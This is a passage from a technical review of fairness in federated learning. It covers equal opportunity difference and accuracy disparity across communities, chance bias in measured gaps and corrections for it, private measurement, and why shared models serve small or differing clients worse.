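This sum is zero if the qualified members of both groups have the same distribution across communities. Duan and colleagues consider that unlikely for race and neighbourhood because of the history of racial segregation. The sum is also zero if $t_c$ is the same in every community, since each group's weights add up to one.

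For example, suppose 100 members of a protected group are ill, of whom 80 go to the North clinic and 20 to the South clinic. Another 100 ill people are not in the group, and 20 of them go to North and 80 to South. The model detects 60 per cent of illnesses at North and 90 per cent at South, whichever group the patient belongs to. The overall true positive rates are:

- protected group: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66
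- everyone else: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.84

The EOD is zero at each clinic but 0.18 overall.

Equal accuracy across clinics doesn't guarantee group fairness overall. Suppose each clinic also sees 100 healthy people, and the model correctly clears all of them at North but only 70 at South. Accuracy is then (60 + 100) / 200 = 0.80 at North and (90 + 70) / 200 = 0.80 at South, so AD is zero. Both clinics are fair internally, but the overall EOD is still 0.18. Requiring equal true positive rates across the clinics would have removed this difference, but Duan and colleagues decided against that requirement for communities.

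*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives a more extreme example with loans. Women make up 90 per cent of the applicants at one lender, and men make up 90 per cent at another. The model approves everyone at the second lender and nobody at the first. Each lender treats its male and female applicants identically, but if the lenders are the same size, 90 per cent of men get a loan and only 10 per cent of women do. If half the applicants at each lender would repay, the model is right half the time at both, so accuracy disparity is zero.

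The opposite example has equal numbers of men and women at both lenders. The model approves only the men at one lender and only the women at the other. Half of each sex gets a loan overall, so the model satisfies demographic parity globally, even though sex decides the outcome at each lender.

Hamman and Dutta measure such gaps with mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount a prediction reveals about a person's sex. They split the global and local gaps into three parts:

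$$I(A;\hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad I(A;\hat{Y} \mid C) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}.$$

Unique disparity contributes to both gaps. Redundant disparity contributes only to the global gap, and in the first loan example it accounts for all 0.53 bits of that gap. Masked disparity contributes only to the local gap, as in the second example. Hamman and Dutta prove that eliminating the local gap also eliminates the global one exactly when redundant disparity is zero. This is guaranteed if every client has the same mix of groups.

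Experiments by Ezzeldin and colleagues fit this theory. They had each client reweight its own data to reduce the gap between groups, then averaged the models as usual. On Adult data with men and women spread almost evenly across clients, this reduced the overall EOD from 0.180 to 0.014. When the mixes were very uneven, the EOD only fell from 0.174 to 0.065. With the US states as clients, the gap between white and non-white people rose from 0.062 to 0.066. *FedFACT* (2025) describes the trade-off between global and local fairness as intrinsic when clients have different mixes of groups.

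### Testing methods on both measures

Duan and colleagues compared four methods on EOD and AD. FedAvg is designed for neither kind of fairness. To improve community fairness, q-FedAvg gives more weight to clients with high losses. To improve global group fairness, Ezzeldin and colleagues' FairFed gives more weight to clients whose own EOD is close to the overall EOD. Duan and colleagues' method, post-FFL, adjusts a trained FedAvg model to meet both fairness requirements.

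| Data | Method | EOD | AD | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FedAvg | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.854 |
| Adult | q-FedAvg | 0.337 | 0.002 | 0.811 |
| Adult | FairFed | 0.017 | 0.362 | 0.846 |
| Adult | post-FFL | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.780 |
| Skin images | FedAvg | 0.092 | 0.311 | 0.769 |
| Skin images | q-FedAvg | 0.071 | 0.267 | 0.730 |
| Skin images | FairFed | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Skin images | post-FFL | 0.012 | 0.089 | 0.623 |

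On Adult, each single-purpose method almost eliminated the gap it targeted and roughly tripled the other. Duan and colleagues write that q-FedAvg improved AD "with little change in group fairness". Their results support this for the skin images, but on Adult the EOD rose from 0.106 to 0.337. That rise is far larger than the ordinary variation between FedAvg runs, since five runs on Adult gave an EOD of 0.10 ± 0.02. On the skin images, the EOD fell from 0.092 to 0.071, which could easily be chance because the margin there is also 0.02.

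FairFed's result on Adult is worse for the smaller community than its average accuracy of 0.846 suggests. Since only about 1.3 per cent of people in the data have a doctorate, an AD of 0.362 implies an accuracy of about 0.85 for people without a doctorate and 0.49 for those with one, which is no better than tossing a coin. (The gap can't be in the other direction, because doctorate holders' accuracy would then have to exceed 1.)

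Duan and colleagues don't explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. A likely reason is that the doctorate community is so small. Nearly all the men and women who determine the EOD are in the other community, so FairFed can close the gap between the sexes while the model remains less accurate for doctorate holders. q-FedAvg can equalize accuracy across the two communities without narrowing the gap between men and women.

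Where clients differ mainly in their mix of protected groups, one method can improve both measures. Ezzeldin and colleagues divided the Adult data among five clients with very different proportions of men and women. FairFed reduced the EOD from 0.174 to 0.017 and the standard deviation of the clients' accuracies from 0.082 to 0.064. A version that put more weight on uniform accuracy reduced the standard deviation only slightly further, to 0.062, and its EOD was higher, at 0.058.

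In 2021, Cui and colleagues combined local group fairness with protection for the worst-served client, although Duan and colleagues report finding no attempt before their own to achieve both group fairness and equal accuracy across communities in federated learning. In one test, Cui and colleagues used records from 11 hospitals to predict which patients would spend more than a week in intensive care. As they tightened the limit on each hospital's racial gap, measured by demographic parity, to a fifth of its original size, the largest gap at any hospital fell from 0.20 to 0.05, while the lowest accuracy at any hospital fell only from 0.62 to 0.60.

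### Can one measure stand in for the other?

A model with a low equal opportunity difference (EOD) can still have a high accuracy disparity (AD), because EOD doesn't count false positives and a small community barely affects it. A model with a low AD can also have a high EOD, but this is less likely if its accuracy is high.

If a model's accuracy for a group is $a$, it makes mistakes about a share $1-a$ of the group. Even if every mistake is a missed positive, and positive cases make up a share $\pi$ of the group, the true positive rate is at least

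$$1 - \frac{1-a}{\pi}.$$

If accuracy is 0.80 and half of each group is ill, this minimum is 0.60, so the EOD can't exceed 0.40. The earlier example of men and women reaches that limit with an AD of zero. If accuracy is 0.95 for both groups, the EOD can't exceed 0.10, even if the groups are separate communities.

This protection disappears when positive cases are rare. For women in the Adult data, $\pi$ is about 0.11, so a model can have an accuracy of 0.89 even with a true positive rate of zero.

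## How far can a measured gap be trusted?

Researchers calculate accuracy disparity (AD) from a limited number of test cases, so their estimate is, on average, higher than the true gap. The overestimate is largest when communities are small or numerous and the model is about equally accurate for all of them.

### Why chance widens the gap

Suppose a model is right about 80 per cent of people in every community, so the true AD is zero. A researcher tests it on 100 people from each. The standard error of each measured accuracy, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

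$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} = 0.04.$$

Even if a model serves two communities equally well, one might score 0.83 and the other 0.76 by chance. AD compares the highest and lowest scores, so the gap due to chance tends to grow with the number of communities. The table shows the average AD that chance alone would produce, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Communities | 100 test cases each | 1,000 each | 10,000 each |
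|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.201 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

The average measured AD over repeated test samples is at least as large as the true gap, although a single measurement can be smaller. The highest measured accuracy is at least as high as the measured accuracy of the community that the model truly serves best, which on average equals that community's true accuracy. Likewise, the lowest measured accuracy is on average no higher than the lowest true accuracy. This upward bias almost disappears when the true gap is large. With two communities at true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70 and 100 test cases each, chance will hardly ever reverse their order, so the average AD is very close to 0.20.

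Other measures of disparity have the same problem. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated six of them, including AD and variance, with 5,000 people divided evenly among 5 to 150 groups. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true variation is the same.

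Averaging the best and worst tenths of clients doesn't remove the bias either. This matters in experiments like Hahn and colleagues' on CelebA, with 9,343 clients and a gap of 44 points. If every client had a true accuracy of 90 per cent and only five test photographs, the best tenth would score 100 per cent and the worst tenth about 62 per cent, a gap of 38 points from chance alone.

### How to allow for chance

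Larger test sets reduce chance error, but halving it takes four times as many cases. For ten communities with accuracies near 0.80, reducing the average gap due to chance to 0.02 would take about 3,800 test cases from each.

Small communities may have too few test examples to measure a gap reliably. *Federated Learning Meets Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) uses the doctorate split of the Adult data and keeps 10 per cent for testing, which is about 41 people with a doctorate and 3,215 without. At an accuracy of 70 per cent, the doctorate group's standard error is 0.07. If a test set of this size had produced the gap of 0.126 that Mohri and colleagues found, the gap's 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.27, so chance could explain the whole gap. Mohri and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs, which smooths out differences between training runs. But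 if every run uses the same test set, averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which people are in that set.

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for very small groups. If a model is right about ten people out of ten, the formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent. The Wilson interval, which the testing toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for accuracy, runs from 72 to 100 per cent for the same result.

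Intervals for each community still don't correct AD, because AD picks the two extremes after seeing the results. A simple check is to simulate a model with no gap:

1. Assume that every community has the same true accuracy, equal to the overall figure.
2. Draw a random number of correct answers for each community, given how many test cases it has.
3. Calculate AD, and repeat this several thousand times.

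If the measured AD is larger than 95 per cent of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Duan and colleagues gave five communities the same mix of skin images, and FedAvg still had an AD of 0.034. They kept a fifth of the roughly 10,000 images for testing, so each community can have had at most about 400 test images. With that many images and an accuracy of 0.70, chance alone would produce an average AD of about 0.05. Their fairness method raised AD to 0.056 in this test, but that is close to the chance level, so it isn't evidence that the method did any harm.

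Variance has a more direct correction. Lum and colleagues show that, on average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. Subtracting the second term gives

$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(a_c-\bar a)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}s_c^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average accuracy and $s_c$ is the standard error for community $c$. Suppose ten clinics have measured accuracies around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each has 100 test cases. The measured variance is 0.0025, of which about 0.0016 is chance. The corrected standard deviation is √0.0009 = 0.03. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias. They give no such correction for AD, whose bias depends on all the true accuracies at once.

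Intervals for the corrected variance are usually calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases with replacement and recalculates the variance. Each resample adds its own chance error, so the results are too high again. In simulations with 100 groups, 95 per cent intervals never contained the true variance when the groups had equal accuracy, and contained it only 60 to 68 per cent of the time when accuracies differed. Subtracting roughly twice the squared standard error from each bootstrap result raised this coverage rate to between 93 and 99.7 per cent.

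Correcting the intervals can reverse a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-federated model on Adult and compared its true positive rates across eight age bands and five racial groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite disparities by both age and race, but the corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age band made up only 0.1 per cent of the test set, or about 15 people.

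*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for groups of this size. *meval* lets users exclude groups below a minimum size, but Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalise people already marginalised. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes reporting such groups as unresolved, along with their size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. In its experiments, a test detected a planted gap of 0.15 about 95 per cent of the time with 120 people in the group, but only 9 per cent of the time with five. If there is reason to suspect harm in a group too small to test, the paper recommends using other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the institution has treated the group in the past.

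### Training the same model again

All these corrections treat the model as fixed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tests fairness adjustments to early warning systems, states that its bootstrap intervals leave out the variation that retraining would cause. Training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order, so two runs of the same method produce different models.

Duan and colleagues report an AD of 0.14 ± 0.11 for FedAvg on the doctorate split. The ± is a 95 per cent margin for the average over five runs, so individual runs had a standard deviation of at least 0.09. The margins were much smaller for the diabetes patients (± 0.02) and the skin images (± 0.03).

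The single-run results on Adult, including q-FedAvg's AD of 0.002, need caution. Duan and colleagues keep a fifth of each community for testing. If the doctorate community has the 413 people that Mohri and colleagues count, its test set has about 83 people, and one more correct prediction changes its accuracy by 0.012. With a test set that small, even a model with no true gap would have a measured AD of about 0.03 on average, so a result of 0.002 is partly luck. The gaps of exactly zero that a text-classification study reports need the same caution.

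Worst-client accuracy can vary even more. Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes*, tested ten methods with 20 clients on collections of small photographs. One of them, FedBABU, trains a shared model and then fine-tunes a copy for each client. When each client had only 20 of 100 classes, FedBABU's worst-client accuracy averaged 51.94 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 31.17 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval would extend 77 points either way, so we can learn almost nothing from the average. The standard deviation exceeded 20 points in three of the 11 settings (the paper's text gives the number as four).

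The comparison across all 11 settings is more convincing. FedBABU's average accuracy was 87.6 per cent, close to the 88.1 per cent of Dehghanpour and colleagues' own method, but its gap between best and worst clients averaged 38.4 points, compared with 9.7 for theirs. FedBABU had the larger gap in every setting, which would be very unlikely if neither method tended to produce larger gaps. However, AD ranked methods inconsistently in a study of brain tumours, so such consistency isn't guaranteed.

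It is also easy to miss a real difference with few runs. In *Hidden in Rounds*, Bashir and Dagiuklas (2026) simulated clients on a crowded wi-fi network and asked whether a model learns less about some classes of image when certain clients often fail to deliver their updates. In one setting, accuracy on the worst class was 10.2 points lower, but the 95 per cent interval from five runs ranged from a loss of 21 points to no loss. They point out that this doesn't show the effect is zero.

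They also measured accuracy on a class fixed in advance, the one most common at the client least likely to take part. This avoids choosing the worst class after training, and the intervals were narrower in four of the five settings they report. A hospital network could similarly name the clinic it is worried about before looking at the results.

### Equally accurate models can fail different clients

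Suppose two clinics are the same size. One model is right for 85 per cent of patients at both, and another is right for 95 per cent at the first and 75 per cent at the second. Both models are 85 per cent accurate overall, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to prefer either. This is an example of model multiplicity, in which models perform equally well overall but make different predictions.

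In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) train many models and keep those that perform about as well as a baseline, a collection called a Rashomon set. A model belongs to the "global" set if it matches the baseline on average across clients, and to a "t-agreement" set if it matches the baseline at a given share of clients.

In one paper's example, three clients have 1,000, 500 and 500 test cases, and two models differ in accuracy by 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 respectively. The average difference, weighted by test cases, is 0.0015. With a tolerance of 0.002, the models match globally but not at the third client.

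Heilmann and colleagues trained 400 models per configuration, varying the starting parameters, the number of rounds and how many clients took part in each round. For ACS Income, a census dataset divided among 20 clients, at least 50 models matched the baseline globally to within 0.4 percentage points, but none came within 4 points of it at as many as 90 per cent of the clients. Either gains at some clients cancelled out losses at others, or the clients with large differences had little data.

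They didn't calculate AD, but they compared how often 50 globally similar models made each prediction for men and for women, and the difference varied a great deal from client to client. This suggests that a developer can sometimes get a fairer model with almost no loss of overall accuracy by training several and choosing among them. However, the smallest measured gap out of 50 is probably small partly by luck, so it is likely to be an underestimate. The developer should measure the chosen model's gap again on new test data.

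### Whose test cases?

Dehghanpour and colleagues give each client test images of each class in proportion to its training images. A client with 30 per cent of the cat images in the training set gets 30 per cent of those in the test set. The test then measures how well the model works for each client's own population.

A shared test set can hide the gap. Suppose a global model recognises 95 per cent of cats and 75 per cent of dogs. One client's photographs are 90 per cent cats and 10 per cent dogs, and the other's are half cats and half dogs. The model's accuracy is 0.93 on the first client's data and 0.85 on the second's, so AD is 0.08. On a shared test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the model has a single accuracy of 0.85, which doesn't show the difference between the clients. A shared set can reveal a gap only if it records which community each example comes from and has enough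 examples from each.

A measured gap also depends on how the server combines clients' results. Heilmann and colleagues report that their models disagreed far more on a central test set than in federated testing. They measured disagreement by discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that would change if another model from the set replaced the baseline. But their federated formula multiplies each client's share by its fraction of the data and keeps the largest product instead of adding the products. If a rival model changed 10 per cent of predictions at each of 20 equal clients, the central figure would be 10 per cent and the federated one 0.5 per cent. At least part of the reported difference therefore comes from the formula.

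### Measuring the gap when data stay private

When each community is a client, the server needs very little data from each one to measure AD. Each client tests the model and reports how many cases it tested and how many the model got right. The server uses these counts to calculate each client's accuracy and compares the results. In Duan and colleagues' method, each client sends eight numbers, which are the shares of its people with each combination of prediction, true answer and protected attribute. The server can use these to calculate both AD and the equal opportunity difference.

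Even these summaries can reveal, for instance, that a particular hospital's patients get poor predictions. Secure aggregation, which Ezzeldin and colleagues' method uses, prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the clients' numbers. The server can't determine the highest and lowest accuracies from a sum, so it can calculate average accuracy but not AD. It could still calculate the variance if each client also submitted the square of its accuracy, because the variance depends only on these two sums and the number of clients.

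Histograms, which Heilmann and colleagues propose for other statistics, offer another way around this. To adapt them to AD, each client would add one to the count for the bracket that contains its accuracy, for example 80 to 85 per cent. The server would see only the totals and could estimate AD to within the width of a bracket. But if clients add random noise for extra privacy, an empty bracket may appear occupied. This can distort the estimate, because AD depends only on the lowest and highest occupied brackets.

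Secure aggregation is better suited to demographic groups that are spread across clients. Suppose a model is right about 30 of 50 patients aged over 60 at one hospital and 120 of 150 at another. Its accuracy for the group is 150 out of 200, or 75%, which can be calculated without either hospital disclosing its own figures. The hospitals must submit counts, because averaging their percentages (60% and 80%) would give 70%.

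*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for measuring group fairness privately. Each client counts its predictions by protected group, adds random noise to the counts and encrypts them. The server adds the encrypted counts, and the clients jointly decrypt only the totals. The same procedure would work for counts of correct predictions.

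The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published result. It distorts measured accuracy most for small groups. At Ali and colleagues' privacy setting, the noise that one client adds to a count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. This changes the accuracy by less than 0.001 for a group of 3,215 people, but by about 0.07 for a group of 41, as much as the sampling error. If the 41 people were spread across 20 hospitals and each hospital added its own noise, the error would be about 0.31, making the measurement useless.

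The system also checks that each reported count falls within the possible range. A hospital can't claim more correct predictions than it has patients, but it could still report a false count within that range.

A measured gap is hard to trust if the records of outcomes are incomplete. A keyboard app can record the right answer as soon as the user types the next word, but a hospital may never find out whether a former patient was readmitted elsewhere. Suppose a clinic tests a model on 100 patients and knows the outcome for 80, and the model was right about 68 of them. Its accuracy for those 80 is 0.85, but its accuracy for all 100 could be between 0.68 and 0.88.

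Missing community labels can also distort a measured gap. Duan and colleagues list "NULL" as one of the routes of admission for diabetes patients, meaning that nobody recorded the route. If the model were most or least accurate for those patients, the accuracy disparity would partly reflect how hospitals keep records.

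## Why can a shared model be less accurate for one community?

An accuracy gap too large to be explained by chance or missing records comes from the communities' data or from how the clients trained the model. A community may have too few examples to influence the averaged model, its data may be unlike everyone else's, or its devices may rarely take part in training. Measures that protect privacy or keep out attackers can also reduce a community's influence on the model. These causes often occur together, and few experiments separate them.

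### Small communities count for little

FedAvg minimises the average loss over all examples. Mohri and colleagues prove that this can leave one client worse off than necessary, even if the clients have unlimited data. Their proof uses two clients with equal amounts of data. Every example has the same input, so the model must always give the same answer. The first client's label is always 1, and the second client's label is 1 or 0 with equal probability.

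Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to label 1. Three quarters of all the labels are 1, so the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{4}\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 3/4$. The alternative is to minimise the larger of the two clients' losses, which gives $p = 1/2$.

| | Lowest average loss ($p = 3/4$) | Lowest worst loss ($p = 1/2$) |
|---|---|---|
| First client's loss | ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
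| Second client's loss | ln(4/√3) ≈ 0.837 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Average | 0.562 | 0.693 |

The worst loss under averaging is higher by ln(2/√3), or about 0.144. Collecting more data doesn't help, because three quarters of the labels would still be 1. The gap between the two clients' losses widens if the first client has more data than the second. If the first client had 90 per cent of the examples, the average loss would be lowest at $p = 0.95$, and the second client's loss would rise to 1.52 while the first client's fell to 0.05.

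The proof is about loss, and equal loss doesn't mean equal accuracy. At $p = 3/4$ the model always predicts 1, so it is right 100 per cent of the time for the first client and 50 per cent for the second. At $p = 1/2$ the two clients' losses are equal, but the model gives both labels the same probability. If the software breaks ties in favour of 1, the accuracies are still 100 and 50 per cent. No model can predict the second client's fair coin flips correctly more than half the time, so the only way to equalise accuracy here is to reduce the first client's.

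Weighting communities by their amount of data can also make the model less accurate for a small community than it could be. Suppose 900 patients at one hospital and 100 at another have the same faint shadow on their X-rays. Radiologists label it "pneumonia" in 70 per cent of cases at the first hospital and 20 per cent at the second. In the combined data, 65 per cent of these shadows are labelled pneumonia, so the model predicts pneumonia for all of them. It is right 70 per cent of the time at the first hospital but only 20 per cent at the second, where predicting no pneumonia would be right 80 per cent of the time. A model that takes the patient's hospital as an input can avoid this conflict by predicting differently for each hospital, and Mohri and colleagues' framework allows such an input.

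An experiment on the Adult data shows that 413 doctorate holders have little influence on a model trained on all 32,561 people. The experiment compared simple logistic regression models trained on each community separately with one trained on everyone together.

| Training data | Accuracy for doctorate holders (%) | Accuracy for everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate holders only | 73.58 | 53.12 |
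| Everyone else only | 69.46 | 82.29 |
| Both communities | 69.61 | 82.24 |

Adding the doctorate holders to the training data raised their own accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. A model trained only on their data was four percentage points more accurate for them than the shared model, despite having about one-eightieth as much data, but it was little better than random guessing for the rest of the population.

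Weighting explains only part of the gap. If each community used the model trained on its own data, accuracy would still be 73.58 per cent for doctorate holders and 82.29 per cent for everyone else, a gap of 8.7 points. This may be partly because there are only 413 examples of doctorate holders, and partly because their incomes may be harder to predict from the census answers.

Mohri and colleagues found a similar pattern with two kinds of text rather than two communities of people. They trained a model to predict words in film dialogue (about 2.4 million words) and written documents (about 1 million). They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. For documents, which had less data, perplexity rose 15 per cent, from 84.0 with a model trained on documents alone to 97.0 with the shared model. For dialogue, it rose only 2 per cent, from 61.0 to 62.5.

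*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an "aggregation bias" in which weighting clients by dataset size produces models that reflect the majority and work poorly for small clients.

### Communities whose data differ

A small weight harms a community only if its data differ from other communities' data. If two communities' data had the same distribution, any model would be equally accurate for both, whatever their sizes. A model can also be much more accurate for one community than for another of equal size. Mohri and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of pictures of shirts, pullovers and T-shirts, treating each type of clothing as a community. Accuracy was 87.8 per cent for pullovers and 86.2 per cent for T-shirts but 71.2 per cent for shirts, which are the hardest to tell from the other two.

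Duan and colleagues tested the effect of heterogeneity by dividing the same datasets among communities in three ways. In the first, every community had the same mix of people. In the second, they separated people by the protected attribute, which is sex in the Adult data and whether a person is over 60 in the skin images. In the third, they distributed both the protected attribute and the outcome unevenly. The table shows the AD of a FedAvg model in each case.

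| Division of the data | Adult | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix everywhere | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Separated by protected attribute | 0.145 | 0.662 |
| Protected attribute and outcome both uneven | 0.070 | 0.451 |

(The last figure appears to be an error, since the accuracies that Duan and colleagues list for that case range from 0.500 to 0.900, an AD of 0.400.)

When every community has the same mix of people, the accuracy gaps between communities are small enough to be mostly chance. Dividing people unevenly greatly increased accuracy disparity (AD) on both datasets, but making a second characteristic uneven as well reduced it. The gap therefore depends on whether communities differ in ways that affect how often the model is right, and more heterogeneity does not always widen it.

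In the Adult data, for example, far more men than women have high incomes. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right for about 89 per cent of women and 69 per cent of men. Separating the sexes therefore creates one community that is much easier to predict. Changing the mix of incomes as well may have made the two communities more similar in how easy they are to predict. Duan and colleagues report only one run of each case, but the order is the same on both datasets.

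Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, varied label frequencies more systematically. They divided 120,000 news articles on four topics among ten clients and trained TextCNN, a small network with 2.7 million parameters, and DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million, to identify each article's topic. DistilBERT had already been trained on books and Wikipedia, and the clients adjusted fewer than 1 per cent of its parameters. The gap here is average accuracy minus worst-client accuracy, in percentage points.

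| Skew parameter | TextCNN: average | Worst client | Gap | DistilBERT: average | Worst client | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 | 32.2 | 80.8 | 30.7 | 50.1 |
| 0.5 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 5.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
| 5.0 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 3.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |

Every row uses the same articles, with equal numbers on each topic, and only their division among clients changes. This is good evidence that an uneven split of labels among clients can produce a large gap even when no topic is rare overall. At a skew parameter of 0.1, the smallest client had 118 articles and the largest 34,742, so differences in client size also contribute.

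The comparison between the two models is much weaker evidence. Naseer and Shoaib conclude that large pre-trained models make the gap worse when clients differ greatly, but the result reversed on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets that the model must classify as positive or negative. There the gap at a skew parameter of 0.1 was 63.2 points for TextCNN and 43.1 for DistilBERT. Naseer and Shoaib suggest that DistilBERT's earlier training was more useful for informal tweets. They used only one random seed, so they tested only one division of the data at each level of skew. A different division could give the smallest client other topics or many more articles. The training procedures also differed, with TextCNN's clients going through their data five times per round and DistilBERT's only once.

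DistilBERT's gaps of exactly zero probably come from the scoring. Naseer and Shoaib test each client on a shared test set, keeping only the classes that appear in that client's training data. A client with articles on all four topics uses the whole test set. If all ten clients do, the same model is scored on the same articles each time, so their accuracies must be identical. At a skew parameter of 1 or 5, nearly every client would have some articles on each topic.

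But TextCNN used the same division of the data and still had gaps of 5.6 and 3.1 points. Perhaps its scores came from the clients' own models after local training rather than from the global model. Whatever the explanation, the zeros don't show that DistilBERT would be equally accurate for ten real communities.

Naseer and Shoaib also tried giving more weight to small clients when averaging DistilBERT's updates. This should have helped if small weights were the only problem. After 20 rounds, worst-client accuracy was 20.5 per cent with ordinary FedAvg, 19.6 per cent with slightly more weight for small clients, and 17.4 per cent with much more. (The paper describes the milder setting as the more aggressive one, but its formula implies the opposite.) Naseer and Shoaib think the small client's updates conflict with what the model has learned from the large ones, so amplifying them doesn't help.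 The differences are too small to establish this, since worst-client accuracy swung between 15 and 32 per cent from round to round.

### How long clients train before averaging

When clients' data differ, each client's training moves the model towards the best parameters for that client's own data. The longer clients train between averages, the further apart their models move, which researchers call client drift. Duan and colleagues varied how many steps each client took per round on the Adult data, with men in one community and women in the other. They found that more local training narrowed the accuracy gap between the communities, although we might expect it to widen the gap.

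| Local steps per round | Worse-served community | Better-served community | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.719 | 0.924 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.923 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 0.921 | 0.153 |
| 6 | 0.799 | 0.924 | 0.125 |
| 15 | 0.801 | 0.912 | 0.110 |
| 30 | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.098 |

Increasing the number of steps from one to three raised accuracy by eight points for the worse-served community and barely changed it for the other. Increasing the number from six to 30 narrowed the gap by another 2.7 points, but only because accuracy fell for the better-served community.

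Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping*, found that the effect depends on the task. They compared one epoch (one pass through a client's data) per round with ten, using 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Dataset | Average accuracy: 1 epoch | 10 epochs | Worst tenth of clients: 1 epoch | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
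| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60.7 | 60.5 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting, one writer per client) | 81.7 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Shakespeare (one role per client) | 50.0 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 47.2 |

On CIFAR-10, divided with a skew parameter of 0.1, longer training raised accuracy for the worst-served clients by seven points and hardly changed the average. The two-point improvement on FEMNIST was well within the variation between runs. On Shakespeare, longer training lowered both the worst-served clients' accuracy and the average. When CIFAR-10 was divided more evenly, longer training lowered average accuracy from 67.8 to 51.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

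Neither experiment isolates the effect of drift. Over the same number of rounds, a client that trains for ten epochs per round does ten times as much training as one that trains for one, and the worst-served clients may simply have needed more training. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the total amount of training fixed while varying how often the clients' models are averaged.

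Results from Xiao and colleagues' own method suggest that the timing of training matters as well as the amount. Each client stops training when it estimates that another epoch would improve its loss too little to justify the extra drift. On CIFAR-10, clients averaged 3.8 epochs per round in the first hundred rounds and 2.0 in the last hundred. Accuracy for the worst tenth of clients was 39.0 per cent, higher than with ten epochs in every round, with about a quarter of the training. When they randomly shuffled each round's epoch counts among the clients, this accuracy was about the same (39.6 per cent). The worst-served clients therefore showed no sign of benefiting from training times suited to their own data. The benefit seems to come from training longer in early rounds and less in later ones.

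Local training can also increase the advantage of large clients. With batches of 50, a hospital with 6,000 records takes 120 steps per epoch and one with 1,000 records takes 20. If every step moved the parameters the same distance in a constant direction, the larger hospital's model would move six times as far. The server would also give it six times the weight, so it would have 36 times the influence. The true ratio is lower because later steps tend to move the model less.

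The FedNova method removes this extra influence by dividing each client's update by its number of steps. Xiao and colleagues compared it with FedAvg using the same number of epochs. FedNova raised accuracy for the worst tenth of clients from 30.7 to 34.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 68.3 to 71.6 on FEMNIST and from 49.4 to 50.4 on Shakespeare. The gain on CIFAR-10 is larger than the standard deviation between runs for either method (2.0 points for FedAvg and 3.4 for FedNova). The gains on the other two datasets are smaller than the variation between runs, so they could be due to chance.

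### Clients that rarely take part

A client influences the model only in the rounds it joins. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) gives an example with two clients and a single parameter $x$. The first client's loss is $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The second client's loss is $(x-100)^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 100$. Their average loss is lowest at $x = 50$.

Suppose the first client is available in 90 per cent of rounds and the second in 10 per cent, independently of each other, and the server averages the models of whichever clients respond. The first client is alone in 81 per cent of rounds, the second is alone in 1 per cent, and both take part in 9 per cent. The parameter then settles, on average, at

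$$\frac{0.81 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 100 + 0.09 \times 50}{0.81 + 0.01 + 0.09} \approx 6.$$

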